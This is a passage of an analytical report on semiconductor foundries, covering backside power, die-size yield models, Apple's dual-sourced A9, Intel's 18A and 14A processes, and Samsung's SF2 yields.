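If the move costs $200 million, that adds $10 a chip when spread over 20 million phone processors, which matters in a cheap product. Over one million AI processors it adds $200 a chip, a small part of each processor's price. For Nvidia or Broadcom, the bigger problem is probably engineers' time, because a team that spends a year adapting the current product for Samsung isn't working on the next one. Wong and colleagues write that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by only about 20%, and that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars.

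### Backside power delivery

Moving a chip design to 18A requires extra work because 18A supplies power from beneath the transistors. In TSMC's N3 and N2, power comes from above, through metal layers that also carry signals. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, Dan Dechene of IBM Research cites a 2% to 6% higher maximum frequency and a 5% to 15% smaller processor core from separating the two.

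Moving the power lines to the back of the chip leaves more room for signal wires, which makes routing easier, but designers have to plan the power supply differently. The old power lines also shielded sensitive signals from interference, so designers need other ways to protect those signals. They can move some long-distance signals, such as the clock, to the back too.

Heat is a bigger worry. To deliver power to the transistors from behind, the factory grinds away nearly all of the silicon beneath them, leaving 1 to 3 micrometres of a wafer that was more than 700 micrometres thick. The removed silicon would have helped spread heat sideways. In simulations of a server processor at imec, a Belgian research centre, backside power made hotspots up to 14°C hotter. Simulations at Taiwan's National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University found a maximum temperature of 80°C with backside power and 57°C without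 it.

Intel reported in 2023 that its test chip had no heat problem, and Intel's *PowerVia Test Shows Industry-Leading Performance* credits techniques that its engineers developed to limit heat. But the chip used a small, efficient PC core, so the result is weak evidence about an AI processor that runs at full load all day. The simulations are not measurements of 18A either. A designer of hot chips would have to measure the heat on its own test chips, and might need to spread out the busiest circuits or improve the cooling.

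Backside power delivery also makes faults harder to find. Engineers normally examine a faulty chip from the back with infrared light, which passes through silicon but not metal. They can also cut and reconnect wires with an ion beam to test a correction before paying for new masks. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) explains that the metal on the back blocks the light and makes these repairs harder.

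Engineers have ways to find faults despite backside power. Intel's designers hid deliberate errors in the test chip, and its validation team found them. *Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* (2025) describes how faults were found on TSMC's A16, a coming process with backside power, by detecting heat instead of light. TSMC's customers will therefore need many of the same skills if they move to A16, so what they learn at Intel would still be useful.

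### How yield depends on the size of the die

Even a perfect redesign can fail commercially if the new foundry has more defects. The simplest way to estimate the effect is the Poisson model:

Y = exp(−A × D0)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the die in square centimetres, and D0 is the defect density, the average number of defects per square centimetre. The model assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die. A die receives A × D0 defects on average, and the formula gives the chance that it receives none.

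About 640 dies of 1 cm², roughly the size of a phone processor, fit on a 300 mm wafer. About 64 dies of 8 cm² fit, a tenth as many rather than an eighth, because larger dies leave more space unused at the edge. Large AI processors use dies of about 8 cm², which is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

The table compares a foundry that has 0.1 defects per square centimetre with a weaker one that has 0.4. All the figures are illustrative. TSMC reportedly achieves the lower density on its 5-nanometre node, according to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance*. The higher density is not an estimate for 18A or SF2. The $30,000 wafer price is a figure Kamal mentions for TSMC.

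| | 1 cm² die | 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 640 | 64 |
| Yield at D0 = 0.1 | 90% (579 dies) | 45% (29 dies) |
| Yield at D0 = 0.4 | 67% (429 dies) | 4% (2 or 3 dies) |
| Cost per working die at D0 = 0.1 | $52 | $1,040 |
| Cost per working die at D0 = 0.4, same wafer price | $70 | $11,500 |
| Wafer price at which the weaker foundry matches the stronger | $22,200 (26% less) | $2,700 (91% less) |

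A foundry that badly wants customers might offer a 26% discount, but a 91% discount would almost certainly put its price far below cost. It could charge only for working dies, but then it would bear the same loss.

A discount also doesn't reduce the number of wafers the designer needs, which may matter more than price in a shortage. To get the same number of working chips, the designer needs 1.35 times as many wafers from the weaker foundry for the small die and 11 times as many for the large one.

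The Poisson model exaggerates the difference, however. Defects tend to cluster, so several often land on one die and spare its neighbours, as IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* explains. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses a formula that allows for this:

Y = (1 + A × D0 / c)^(−c)

A low value of c means that defects cluster strongly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors. With c = 2, the large die yields 51% at the stronger foundry and 15% at the weaker one. The discount needed for the large die falls to 71%, while the discount for the small die hardly changes, at 23%.

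Large AI chips can also work despite many defects. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor launched in 2022, has 144 cores on its die, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* lists only 132 in the finished product. Willison points out in *100x Defect Tolerance* that Nvidia can therefore switch off up to 12 faulty cores and still sell the chip. Suppose cores with spares fill 6 cm² of an 8 cm² die, and only the other 2 cm² must be free of defects. The Poisson model then gives yields of about 82% for the stronger foundry and 45% for the weaker one, and the weaker foundry has to charge 45% less.

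Spare cores take up area, though, and they do not help if the transistors work but are too slow or use too much power. New processes can also have this problem, which D0 does not measure.

On any of these assumptions, small dies are easier to move than large ones. That favours phone processors, basic PC chips and the input and output dies that Nvidia was reportedly considering for Intel. Designers can also divide a large processor into several small dies, or chiplets, and test each one before assembly. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cost model in which doubling a processor from 24 to 48 cores raises its cost by more than 300% on a single die and by 100% with six chiplets. Assembly introduces its own failures, but a designer using chiplets could start by moving one or two of the smaller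 dies and leave the rest at TSMC.

### Apple's A9

In 2015, Apple had the A9, the main chip of the iPhone 6s, made on both Samsung's 14-nanometre process and TSMC's 16-nanometre process. *Apple's A9 SoC Is Dual Sourced From Samsung & TSMC* (Smith, 2015) gives the area of Samsung's version as 96 mm² and TSMC's as 104.5 mm². The difference shows that even two similar processes needed different layouts, so Apple had to tape out the chip twice. According to MacRumors' *TSMC's A9 Chip Outperforming Samsung's in Early iPhone 6s Battery Benchmarks* (2015), early data from users suggested that TSMC had made about 60% of the chips, and later data moved towards an even split.

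Customers could not choose between the TSMC and Samsung versions of Apple's A9 chip, and some early tests suggested that phones with TSMC's version had longer battery life. In an unusual public response, Apple said that battery life in real use varied by only 2% to 3% and that tests under constant heavy load were misleading. Ars Technica's tests put TSMC's chip slightly ahead in most but not all cases, according to 9to5Mac's *New data shows TSMC A9 chip slightly outpaces Samsung version* (2015).

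Apple had an interest in playing down the difference between the TSMC and Samsung versions of its A9 chip, but it could also test far more phones than anyone else. *Analyzing Apple's Statement on TSMC and Samsung A9 SoCs* (Smith and Ho, 2015) judged Apple's figure probably about right. It also noted that chips from a single foundry vary, so comparing one phone with another is weak evidence of a difference between foundries.

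Apple did not say why it had used both foundries. Smith suggested poor yield at one of them, a wish not to depend on a single supplier, or the need to raise production quickly for a phone that sold 13 million units in its first weekend. The arrangement does not seem to have lasted. TSMC made the A10 in the iPhone 7 examined for TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 7 Teardown*, and in 2025 Tom's Hardware described Apple as still tied to TSMC for its iPhone chips.

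The A9 shows that a rich and capable designer can use two foundries for one advanced chip, but the conditions were unusually good. The die was only about 1 cm², the chip sold in very large numbers, and both processes used fin transistors with power delivered from above them. N3 and 18A have much less in common. Design costs have also risen, from about $30 million for a 65-nanometre chip in 2006 to more than $540 million for a 5-nanometre chip in 2020, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

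### When a second source is worth the cost

A designer can have two foundries make the same chip, as Apple did and as Tesla is doing with its AI5 processor, according to Chiam and colleagues. It can also give each foundry different products. This is cheaper because each chip needs only one layout and nobody has to make two versions behave alike, but it gives less protection. If TSMC's factories stopped, an Intel line making basic Mac processors could not start making iPhone processors until Apple had redesigned them for Intel.

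A designer also can't wait for an emergency to start the work. In his interview with Smith, Dai imagined that a 3-nanometre process used for a car chip suddenly became unavailable. An older local factory might make a slower version, but he called the idea somewhat wishful because the company might not have time to adapt the design. To use a second foundry as insurance, the designer has to finish the new version in advance and have some claim on that foundry's capacity, which means paying every year for a backup it may never need. Splitting the orders also gives each foundry fewer wafers to learn from, which can slow improvements in yield.

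The threat of moving to another foundry can save a designer a lot of money. A designer that spends $10 billion a year at TSMC would recover the cost of a $200 million redesign in one year if the threat lowered its prices by 2%. But the threat is weakest in a shortage, when TSMC can sell the same wafers to someone else, so a second foundry is then worth having mainly for the extra chips. Smaller designers may not have much choice. Kamal told Semiconductor Engineering that Apple and Nvidia buy up TSMC's newest capacity and that others are going back to Samsung because they cannot reserve wafers at TSMC.

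Changing foundry adds the least work at the start of a new product. A designer moving from N3 to N2 has to replace the cells and redo the layout even if it stays with TSMC, so choosing Intel or Samsung adds less work than it would for a finished chip. This helps explain why the January 2026 reports about Apple and Nvidia concerned products for 2028 rather than the N3 chips then in short supply.

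## Intel's 18A process and its successors

A designer that turned to Intel in 2026 for a product due in 2028 would probably have used 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, or 14A, the next generation. Both inherit their main features from 18A, so 18A's record is the best guide to them. With 18A, Intel changed the transistor and the way power reaches it at the same time. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, admitted at a Bank of America conference in June 2026 that the company had taken too big a step, which partly explained 18A's delays, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026).

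### RibbonFET

In Intel's earlier processes, as in TSMC's N3, the channel that carries a transistor's current was an upright fin with the gate on three sides. As fins shrank, more current leaked through the part the gate controlled least. RibbonFET, Intel's gate-all-around transistor, replaces the fin with thin horizontal ribbons and wraps the gate around each one. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026), an analysis of a commercial laptop chip, found four stacked ribbons per transistor.

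Better control reduces leakage when the transistor is off and lowers the voltage needed to turn it on. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so running a chip at 0.70 volts instead of 0.75 cuts switching power by about 13%. In a technology brief on the 18A family, Intel (2026) reports that processor cores with the new transistors and backside power run about 30% faster than its fin designs at roughly 0.5 volts. Designers can also trade speed against power by varying the width of the ribbons, whereas with fins they could vary only the number.

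The ribbons are harder to make because the factory has to grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etch away the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon, and fill the narrow gaps with gate material. Those gaps leave little room for the usual ways of making some transistors switch on at a lower voltage than others. Intel instead adjusts the electrical properties of the gate materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025), which summarizes Intel's paper for that year's VLSI Symposium, a chip conference.

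TSMC's N2 and Samsung's SF2 also use gate-all-around transistors, so RibbonFET gives Intel an advantage in kind only over N3.

### PowerVia

Neither N2 nor SF2 has backside power delivery. Intel's version, PowerVia, brings power up through tiny vertical connections in each standard cell. Its main electrical benefit is less voltage droop. When many transistors switch at once, the surge of current briefly lowers the voltage that reaches them, and they slow down. Designers allow for this by running the whole chip at a higher voltage or a lower speed. Intel says the worst droop in an 18A processor core is about a tenth of that on Intel 3, the process it uses for its Xeon 6 server chips, and that this improvement raises the maximum frequency by 5% to 6%. Moving the power lines off the front also reduces the area of logic blocks by 6% to 11%.

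To get these gains, the factory has to bond the finished front of the wafer to a second wafer, grind away the silicon behind the transistors and build more metal layers on the back. TechInsights' *Grid Carbon Beats Process Complexity*, which compares the carbon emissions of 18A and N2, also describes backside power as adding complexity and processing steps.

Intel recovers part of the cost on the front of the wafer, where signal wires no longer compete with power lines for space. The tightest wires on 18A repeat every 32 nanometres, slightly farther apart than the 30 nanometres on the older Intel 3, and the factory can print them with a single exposure. According to Intel, this removes up to 44% of the masks and 42% of the process steps at two of the lowest signal layers. Those percentages cover only these two layers and leave out the work added on the back of the wafer. Intel says only that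 the savings help offset the added cost.

No other company had put backside power into mass production, so customers also needed evidence that it would last. Tom's Hardware cites results showing that none of Intel's test chips failed during 275 hours at 110°C and 85% humidity, up to 1,000 hours at 165°C, or 750 swings between −55°C and 125°C. TSMC's first process with backside power, A16, will connect the supply directly to each transistor's source and drain, the two ends of the channel. Tom's Hardware considers this design more sophisticated than PowerVia.

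### Gains over Intel 3

Intel published the main performance figures for 18A in its 2025 conference paper and those for 18A-P in another paper a year later.

| | 18A compared with Intel 3 | 18A-P compared with 18A |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 18% higher at 0.75 V, 25% higher at 1.1 V | 9% higher at the same power |
| Power at the same speed | 38% lower at 0.75 V, 36% lower at 1.1 V | 18% lower |
| Density | 1.3 times | About the same |

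A designer can take the full speed gain, the full power saving, or part of each. Intel measured both figures on part of an Arm processor core, a common test circuit, so a complete chip with memory, input and output circuits, and long wires may gain less.

The density figure agrees with the dimensions Intel has disclosed. The spacing between gates is 50 nanometres on both processes, but cells in the fast library are 180 nanometres tall instead of 240, and those in the dense library are 160 instead of 210. The shorter cells alone therefore fit 1.31 to 1.33 times as much logic into the same area.

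Tom's Hardware points out that 18A seems to stop at 1.1 volts, while Intel 3 supports up to 1.3. Desktop and server processors use high voltages for short bursts of maximum speed, so 18A may suit them less well than it suits laptops.

### 18A compared with N3 and N2

Intel's percentages don't show how 18A compares with TSMC's processes, because each company measures progress against its own previous node. Independent estimates exist mainly for density. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports density estimates that TechInsights calculated from papers both companies presented at a conference before either process was on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A production starts before TSMC’s competing N2 tech* adds a density range for N3-class processes from the chip website WikiChip.

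| | 18A | N3 class | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, dense cells (million transistors per mm²) | 238 | 180–220 | 313 |
| Memory cell (µm²) | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.0175 |
| Backside power | Yes | No | No |

On these estimates, N2 fits 32% more transistors into a given area than 18A, and 18A fits between 8% and 32% more than N3. Samsung's SF2 is almost as dense as 18A, at 231 million transistors per mm². A block of dense logic that takes up 100 mm² on N2 would need about 132 mm² on 18A, which means fewer dies per wafer and a lower yield at the same defect density.

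Real chips differ from these estimates, which cover only dense cells, because designers mix those with faster, larger ones, according to TechSpot. TSMC's own density claims assume a chip that is half logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits. On that basis TSMC credits N2 with only 1.15 times the density of the previous generation, whereas the table's figures work out to at least 1.4 times for logic alone. Panther Lake, the first 18A product, doesn't use the process's full density either. Its tightest wires repeat every 36 nanometres, not 32, according to Tom's Hardware. But wire spacing alone is a poor guide to density. SemiAnalysis measured 32.5 nanometres in a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, yet SMIC's process is 38% less dense than 18A's dense library.

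Memory is easier to compare because every company reports the size of the cell that stores one bit of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. Before 18A chips were on sale, *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements* (van Gerven, 2025) called SRAM density the only available point of comparison. The 18A cell is the same size as the cell in N3E, the cheaper version of N3, and 20% larger than the cell in N2.

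The density of a memory block depends not only on cell size but also on the circuits that find, read and write the bits. TechPowerUp reports 38.1 million bits per square millimetre for a complete 18A block, about the same as N2. Intel places the power connections in the surrounding circuits instead of the cells, which could explain how 18A matches N2's density with larger cells. The 2025 Tom's Hardware article gives only 31.8 million for 18A, but this is almost exactly N2's density scaled by the ratio of the cell sizes, so it may be an estimate and not a measurement. If Intel's higher figure holds in products, 18A's disadvantage in chips with large caches is much smaller than its cell size suggests.

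Estimates of speed are even less reliable. TechInsights thought 18A could be faster than N2, and Tom's Hardware wrote that analysts expected it to be more power-efficient as well. Both judgements came before buyers could test chips from the two processes. A convincing test would compare the same design made on both, just as Apple had the A9 made on two different processes. On current evidence, 18A looks competitive with N2 for fast processor cores but clearly behind it for dense logic. It is probably better than N3 for both.

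### Panther Lake in January 2026

Intel had just begun to sell its first 18A product when DIGITIMES reported that Apple and Nvidia were looking at Intel. The product, Panther Lake, is a laptop processor sold as Core Ultra Series 3, and Intel makes its compute die on 18A. Intel had promised to ship one version by the end of 2025 and shipped three. It formally launched the family at the CES trade show in January, with more than 200 laptop designs planned, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), its prepared remarks for the 22 January call.

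This was progress for a company that had struggled with new processes for a decade. It showed that RibbonFET and PowerVia worked together in a product customers could buy. Intel also cited battery life of up to 27 hours and a 70% improvement in graphics over the previous generation. Those results depend on the chip's design and its other dies as well as on 18A.

But the launch did not show that Intel could make the chips cheaply. Harold noted in *Panther Lake lands on 18A* that Intel did not disclose yields when it previewed Panther Lake in 2025. On the January call, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said yields were improving steadily and matched internal plans, but were "still below where I want them to be".

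Intel's forecast supported his caution. The company expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 37.9% to about 34.5% in the next quarter, partly because it would be making more 18A chips. An outside customer might not accept a chip that reduced its margin, but Intel could, because it wanted to establish the process and defend its laptop business.

Panther Lake is also limited evidence of whether 18A suits large AI processors. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* (2026) stresses that the first high-volume products on 18A, SF2 and N2 are laptop and phone chips. By October Intel was also selling Clearwater Forest, a server processor made on 18A, but no company had yet sold a large AI processor made on that process.

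### Yield and cost during 2026

Intel reported better news about 18A each quarter. In April it said yields were ahead of internal projections. Zinsner added that the company expected to reach Tan's year-end yield target by mid-year, according to MarketBeat. In June he said Intel had first stabilised its chips' performance and was now raising the yield month by month. In July the research firm BlueFin concluded that Intel had overcome its earlier yield problems, according to TechNews' *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產* (2026).

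All these statements describe whether yields are improving or how they compare with a target, but none gives an actual yield. A company can beat its projections because it set them low. Yields can rise quickly from 30% as well as from 60%, and a process with a poor yield has more room to improve fast.

Yield also can't be calculated from Intel's cost figures alone. Intel said in July that the cost of the main Panther Lake chip had fallen by about half since the start of the year, and that it expected to cut the cost by another 20% by December. If higher yield were the only cause of the first drop, yield would have had to double, perhaps from 30% to 60% or from 40% to 80%. But Intel also credited faster production and fuller factories, which make each wafer cheaper. Yield therefore probably rose by less, and the starting yield is unknown.

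Intel reported further results on its 29 October call, which Hsiao (2026) summarised for DIGITIMES in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. The 40% probably covers a wider range of products than July's 50% or starts from a later date, because the two figures cannot describe the same chip over the same period unless costs rose in between. Hsiao writes that the savings were reaching individual products and the foundry business at different speeds, so progress on 18A is an incomplete measure of Intel's recovery.

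Three weeks later, Shilov (2026) reported a yield of 70% in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. How useful that yield is to a customer depends on the size of the die. If it applies to a die of 1 cm², the Poisson yield formula implies about 0.36 defects per square centimetre, and only 6% of 8 cm² dies on the same process would be free of defects. If defects cluster, as they usually do, that share rises to about 15%. A 70% yield at 1 cm² would therefore be good enough for many laptop chips but poor for a large AI processor without spare cores. If the 70% refers to a smaller die, the defect density is higher and the yield of large dies is even lower.

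### What the foundry loses

The foundry revenue and operating loss that Intel reports each quarter give a more complete picture than selected facts about 18A. The third-quarter figures come from AlphaSense's *Intel Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call.

| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue from outside customers | Operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $4.5 billion | $222 million | $2.5 billion | 56% |
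| Q1 2026 | $5.4 billion | $174 million | $2.4 billion | 44% |
| Q2 2026 | $5.8 billion | $293 million | $2.1 billion | 36% |
| Q3 2026 | $6.7 billion | $411 million | $1.9 billion | 28% |

The division's loss shrank while 18A production grew, which is good evidence that costs were falling. In the second quarter alone, 18A output rose by more than 50% and beat Intel's target by about 25%. If each additional wafer had added to the loss, this growth would have tended to widen it. Better results on Intel 3 and Intel 4 also helped reduce the loss.

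The division still lost $8.9 billion in these four quarters. Tom's Hardware (2026) explains that the division carries the full cost of starting 18A, including low early yields and the depreciation of new machines, as well as the cost of research on 14A. The losses also began before 18A production did. The division has usually lost about $2 billion a quarter since early 2024 (권, 2026). Its worst quarter was the third of 2024, when it lost $5.8 billion after writing down $3.1 billion of capacity on Intel 7, an older process.

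Outside customers supplied only 6% of the division's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and most of the increase from the second quarter came from a customer programme that will not recur. Nearly all the rest comes from Intel's own product divisions, so the size of the division's loss depends partly on the prices Intel charges itself, which do not change what Intel as a whole spends on manufacturing.

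The losses matter to outside customers mainly because they raise doubts about whether Intel will stay in the business. A designer that moves to Intel needs the factory to keep running for years after tape-out and will probably want a successor process for its next product.

### Why outside customers are offered 18A-P

Intel makes its own products on the original 18A and presents 18A-P as the version for outside customers. Intel's engineers could design Panther Lake around the limits of the original, but designers of phone, server and AI chips need a wider choice of transistors. A customer that began work in 2026 would not have a product before about 2028, so it had little reason to choose the older version. It could also start with a finished design kit, because Intel delivered version 1.0 for 18A-P at the end of 2025.

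The revision adds narrow transistors, which save power in circuits that do not need to be fast, and a faster transistor that Intel calls Power Boost. Power Boost has low-resistance contacts on both the front and the back, and PowerVia makes the back contact possible. Intel reports that Power Boost raises frequency by more than 10% on the paths that limit a chip's speed. Designers also get at least five pairs of switching voltages instead of four.

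18A-P also reduces the variation between chips. Even dies without defects differ slightly, so designers have to make sure that a chip still works with the slowest acceptable transistors. Intel has narrowed the range between slow and fast transistors by about a third. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A-P process node* explains that more dies should then meet their targets for speed and power, but that the change does not lower the defect density. The additional saleable chips will therefore come from dies that would otherwise have missed those targets.

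Intel also improved how the process handles heat, the main worry about backside power. It made the layer that bonds the chip to its supporting wafer conduct heat about 50% better, and design software now adds structures that carry heat away. Together, these changes reduce the temperature rise at very hot spots by up to 40%, according to Intel. A spot that ran 50°C above its surroundings on 18A could run 30°C above them. This makes 18A-P a more plausible process for AI processors, though only a customer's own test chips can confirm the benefit under constant load.

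Existing 18A designs can move to 18A-P without a new layout, but they gain less than designs that use the new transistors. 18A-P has the same density as 18A, so N2 remains denser. When Intel began making small early batches in June 2026, Roach (2026), in *Intel’s performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production*, called 18A-P a surprisingly large revision. In October Tan was aiming for a launch by the end of the year, and 권 expects full operation in 2027, with Intel's own Nova Lake and Diamond Rapids processors among the products. In November Intel said it had signed a first outside customer for 18A-P but did not name the customer (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*).

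### 14A and High-NA lithography

14A will have a second generation of RibbonFET and a new form of backside power that, like TSMC's A16, connects directly to the transistor's source and drain. Intel also plans to print some of its layers with High-NA machines, ASML's newest extreme-ultraviolet systems. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. It limits the smallest feature that a machine can print:

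R = k × λ / NA

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print is kλ/NA wide, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture and k is a factor that depends on the printing method. Both generations of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but the newer one raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. If k is 0.33, the narrowest line shrinks from 13.5 nanometres to about 8. A line and the gap beside it take up twice that width, so in one exposure the older machine can repeat wires every 27 nanometres at best, and the newer one about every 16.

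The older machines can print 18A's tightest wires, which have a pitch of 32 nanometres. A process with much tighter wires has to print some layers in two or more exposures, each with its own mask and extra steps, or use High-NA machines, which can print them in one. A single exposure is simpler and gives fewer opportunities for error, but High-NA machines are very expensive and expose only half the usual area at a time, about 4.3 cm². To make a larger die, the factory has to join two exposures precisely. Designers can avoid this by splitting the chip into smaller chiplets.

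According to 张, Wei said on TSMC's October call that the company would wait until 2030 to start using High-NA machines and would move to 12-inch masks in 2031. Larger masks should let the machines print a full-size die in one exposure again. When an analyst suggested that TSMC was falling behind its competitors, Wei denied that adopting the machines later would put it at a disadvantage. He said that by 2030 the technology would be mature and its cost suitable for volume production.

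Wei has an interest in playing down a rival's lead, but TSMC's plans support his argument. TSMC expects to start volume production of A14 in 2028, two years before it starts using High-NA, and Wei said that more customers were taking part in A14's development than in N2's at the same stage. Customers gain nothing from High-NA itself if TSMC can deliver the same speed, density and yield with more exposures. Intel could still benefit if High-NA gives it a simpler process with fewer defects. In October 2026, Intel was still working with ASML to get the technology ready for production (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*).

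Zinsner's admission about 18A is relevant to that bet because High-NA is another major change, though this time Intel already has experience with the transistor and the backside power supply. Intel says that 14A's defect density and transistor performance are better than 18A's were at the same stage, but 18A had a difficult start, so that is a modest standard. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* (2026), Zinsner compares 14A's progress to that of Intel's 22-nanometre process, which dates from the early 2010s. This again shows how fast defects are falling, but not how many remain.

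In 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or stop work on 14A if it could not win outside customers, according to 권. In the second quarter of 2026 Intel committed to high-volume production in 2028, citing progress with customers and greater demand for its own products. Cancellation is now much less likely because Intel needs 14A for its own chips.

Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit to selected customers in October 2026 and expects to provide version 1.0 by the first quarter of 2027. It plans risk production of its own products in the second half of 2027. BlueFin's analysts expect volume production only in 2029, a year later than Intel does. An outside designer that worked as fast as Intel did with Panther Lake, which went on sale 18 months after the final 18A kit, could have its first 14A chip in the second half of 2028. Wei's estimate of two to three years for a new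 process would put that chip in 2029 or 2030.

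## Samsung's 2-nanometre process

Samsung began making chips with gate-all-around transistors in 2022, on its first 3-nanometre process, about three years before TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A went into volume production. SF2, which Samsung began to mass-produce in 2025, uses the same kind of transistor and still supplies power from the front of the wafer. Samsung therefore avoided introducing a new transistor and backside power at the same time, which delayed 18A. But few designers wanted its 3-nanometre process, so the early start gave its engineers less practice than it might have.

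### From SF3 to SF2P

Samsung's transistor is much like Intel's RibbonFET. Before SF2, Samsung had used its transistor in a processor for wearables, a bitcoin-mining chip and the Exynos 2500 phone processor, according to TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* (2026).

SF2 is closely related to SF3, Samsung's second 3-nanometre process. AnandTech's *Samsung Foundry Unveils Updated Roadmap* reported that Samsung had planned an improved version of SF3 called SF3P, which it refined and renamed SF2 in 2024. TechInsights also considers SF2 more an evolution of SF3 than a large step.

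Samsung's own figures support that view. AnandTech's *Samsung Updates Foundry Roadmap* gives the gains Samsung promised in 2023 for SF2, and *Samsung announces 2nm GAA process has 5% more perf* (Garreffa, 2025) gives those it reported from mass production. The ranges below for SF2P, the improved version, combine the gains in TweakTown's *Samsung reportedly completes basic design of second-gen 2nm GAA process* with newer ones in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Expands 2nm Portfolio Ahead of 2029 SF1.4 Mass Production* (2026).

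| | SF2 over SF3, promised | SF2 over SF3, reported | SF2P over SF2, claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12% higher | 5% higher | 12–15% higher |
| Power | 25% more efficient | 8% more efficient | 25–26% lower |
| Area | 5% smaller | 5% smaller | 8% smaller |

SF2 delivered less than half of the promised speed gain and a third of the promised efficiency gain. Samsung's lower claims for SF2P match what it originally promised for SF2. If SF2P achieves them, it will be about 18% faster than SF3, or use about 31% less power. That would be slightly better than the original promise, but a year late. According to TrendForce, Samsung vice president Shin Jong-shin attributed more than half of the speed and power gains to adjusting the circuit layouts and the process together. Those gains depend on how well a customer's own design uses the new layouts.

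On its call of 29 October 2026, Samsung said it would begin mass production of the Exynos 2700, a phone processor on the second-generation process, in the fourth quarter (김 and 이, 2026, *삼성전자 “파운드리 2나노 수주 과제 전년 대비 2배 이상 증가*). SF2P+, a further version, should follow in 2027 or 2028. Wccftech describes it as an optical shrink, which prints an existing layout at a smaller size, and reports a claim that it will be 20% to 30% faster, which would be a large gain for a shrink.

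In 2024 Samsung planned to introduce backside power delivery in 2027 with a version called SF2Z. The roadmap TrendForce described in July 2026 runs from SF2P+ to SF2X, a version for AI and other heavy computing, and does not mention SF2Z. Samsung has also moved its 1.4-nanometre process from 2027 to 2029, so the 2027 date for SF2Z looks doubtful. TSMC lists its own backside-power process, A16, for 2027.

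### SF2 compared with N2 and 18A

Independent figures exist only for density. SF2 has an estimated 231 million transistors per square millimetre, almost as many as 18A, while N2 fits about 35% more logic than SF2 into the same area. If the same logic takes up 8% less area on SF2P than on SF2, SF2P's density would be about 251 million. That would reduce N2's advantage to 25% and make SF2P about 5% denser than 18A and 18A-P. These estimates cover only dense logic cells.

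Nobody has published speed and power measurements of the same circuit on all three processes. The best evidence comes from the Exynos 2600. It is Samsung's first SF2 product and the first 2-nanometre phone processor on the market, according to TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 Brings 2nm to Smartphones* (2026). Samsung put it in some versions of the Galaxy S26 and S26+ in early 2026 and later in the Galaxy Z Flip 8.

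The Exynos showed that Samsung could make a complex SF2 chip in quantity, but its efficiency was disappointing. 鲍 reports in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* that in some tests outside Korea it used more power than Qualcomm's newest Snapdragon for the same tasks. TSMC made that Snapdragon on a 3-nanometre process, so Samsung's newer node did not give the Exynos an advantage.

Part of the difference may come from the design. Samsung moved the modem, which handles the phone's radio connection, to a separate chip, so tests of a whole phone also include the modem's power use. The two processors also have different cores. Samsung added a copper block that lowers the package's resistance to heat flow by 30%. This helps the chip stay fast under load but does not reduce the energy each task needs.

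The tests are therefore weak evidence about SF2 alone. A customer would still take them seriously because Samsung designed both the chip and the process and had every reason to make them work well together. 鲍 writes that by September Samsung had moved engineers from yield to work on power and heat. The engineers were trying to reduce variation between chips in customers' finished products, which Samsung expected to matter in its talks with large chip designers.

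### The yield reports

Samsung does not publish yields, and nearly all the available figures come from unnamed sources in the Korean press. Sohail's *Exynos 2600 Test Production Run On Samsung's 2nm Process* gives a yield of 30% for the first test run, when TSMC's 2-nanometre trial had already reached 60%. PhoneArena's *Samsung is making excellent progress on a 2 nm Exynos 2600 chip* later reported more than 40%. SamMobile (2026) relayed two Korean reports, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* gave another figure in August.

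| Date | Product | Yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first test run | Exynos 2600 | 30% | Sohail |
| 2025, before mass production | 2-nanometre process | Above 40% | PhoneArena |
| September 2025 | Exynos 2600 | About 50% | Sohail |
| November 2025 | 2-nanometre process | 50–60% | Garreffa |
| 15 January 2026 | 2-nanometre process | Above 50% | SamMobile, citing ZDNet Korea |
| 30 March 2026 | Exynos 2600 | 50% | SamMobile, citing Hankyung |
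| 30 March 2026 | Bitcoin-mining chips | 60% | SamMobile, citing Hankyung |
| July 2026 | SF2 | 50–60% | TechInsights |
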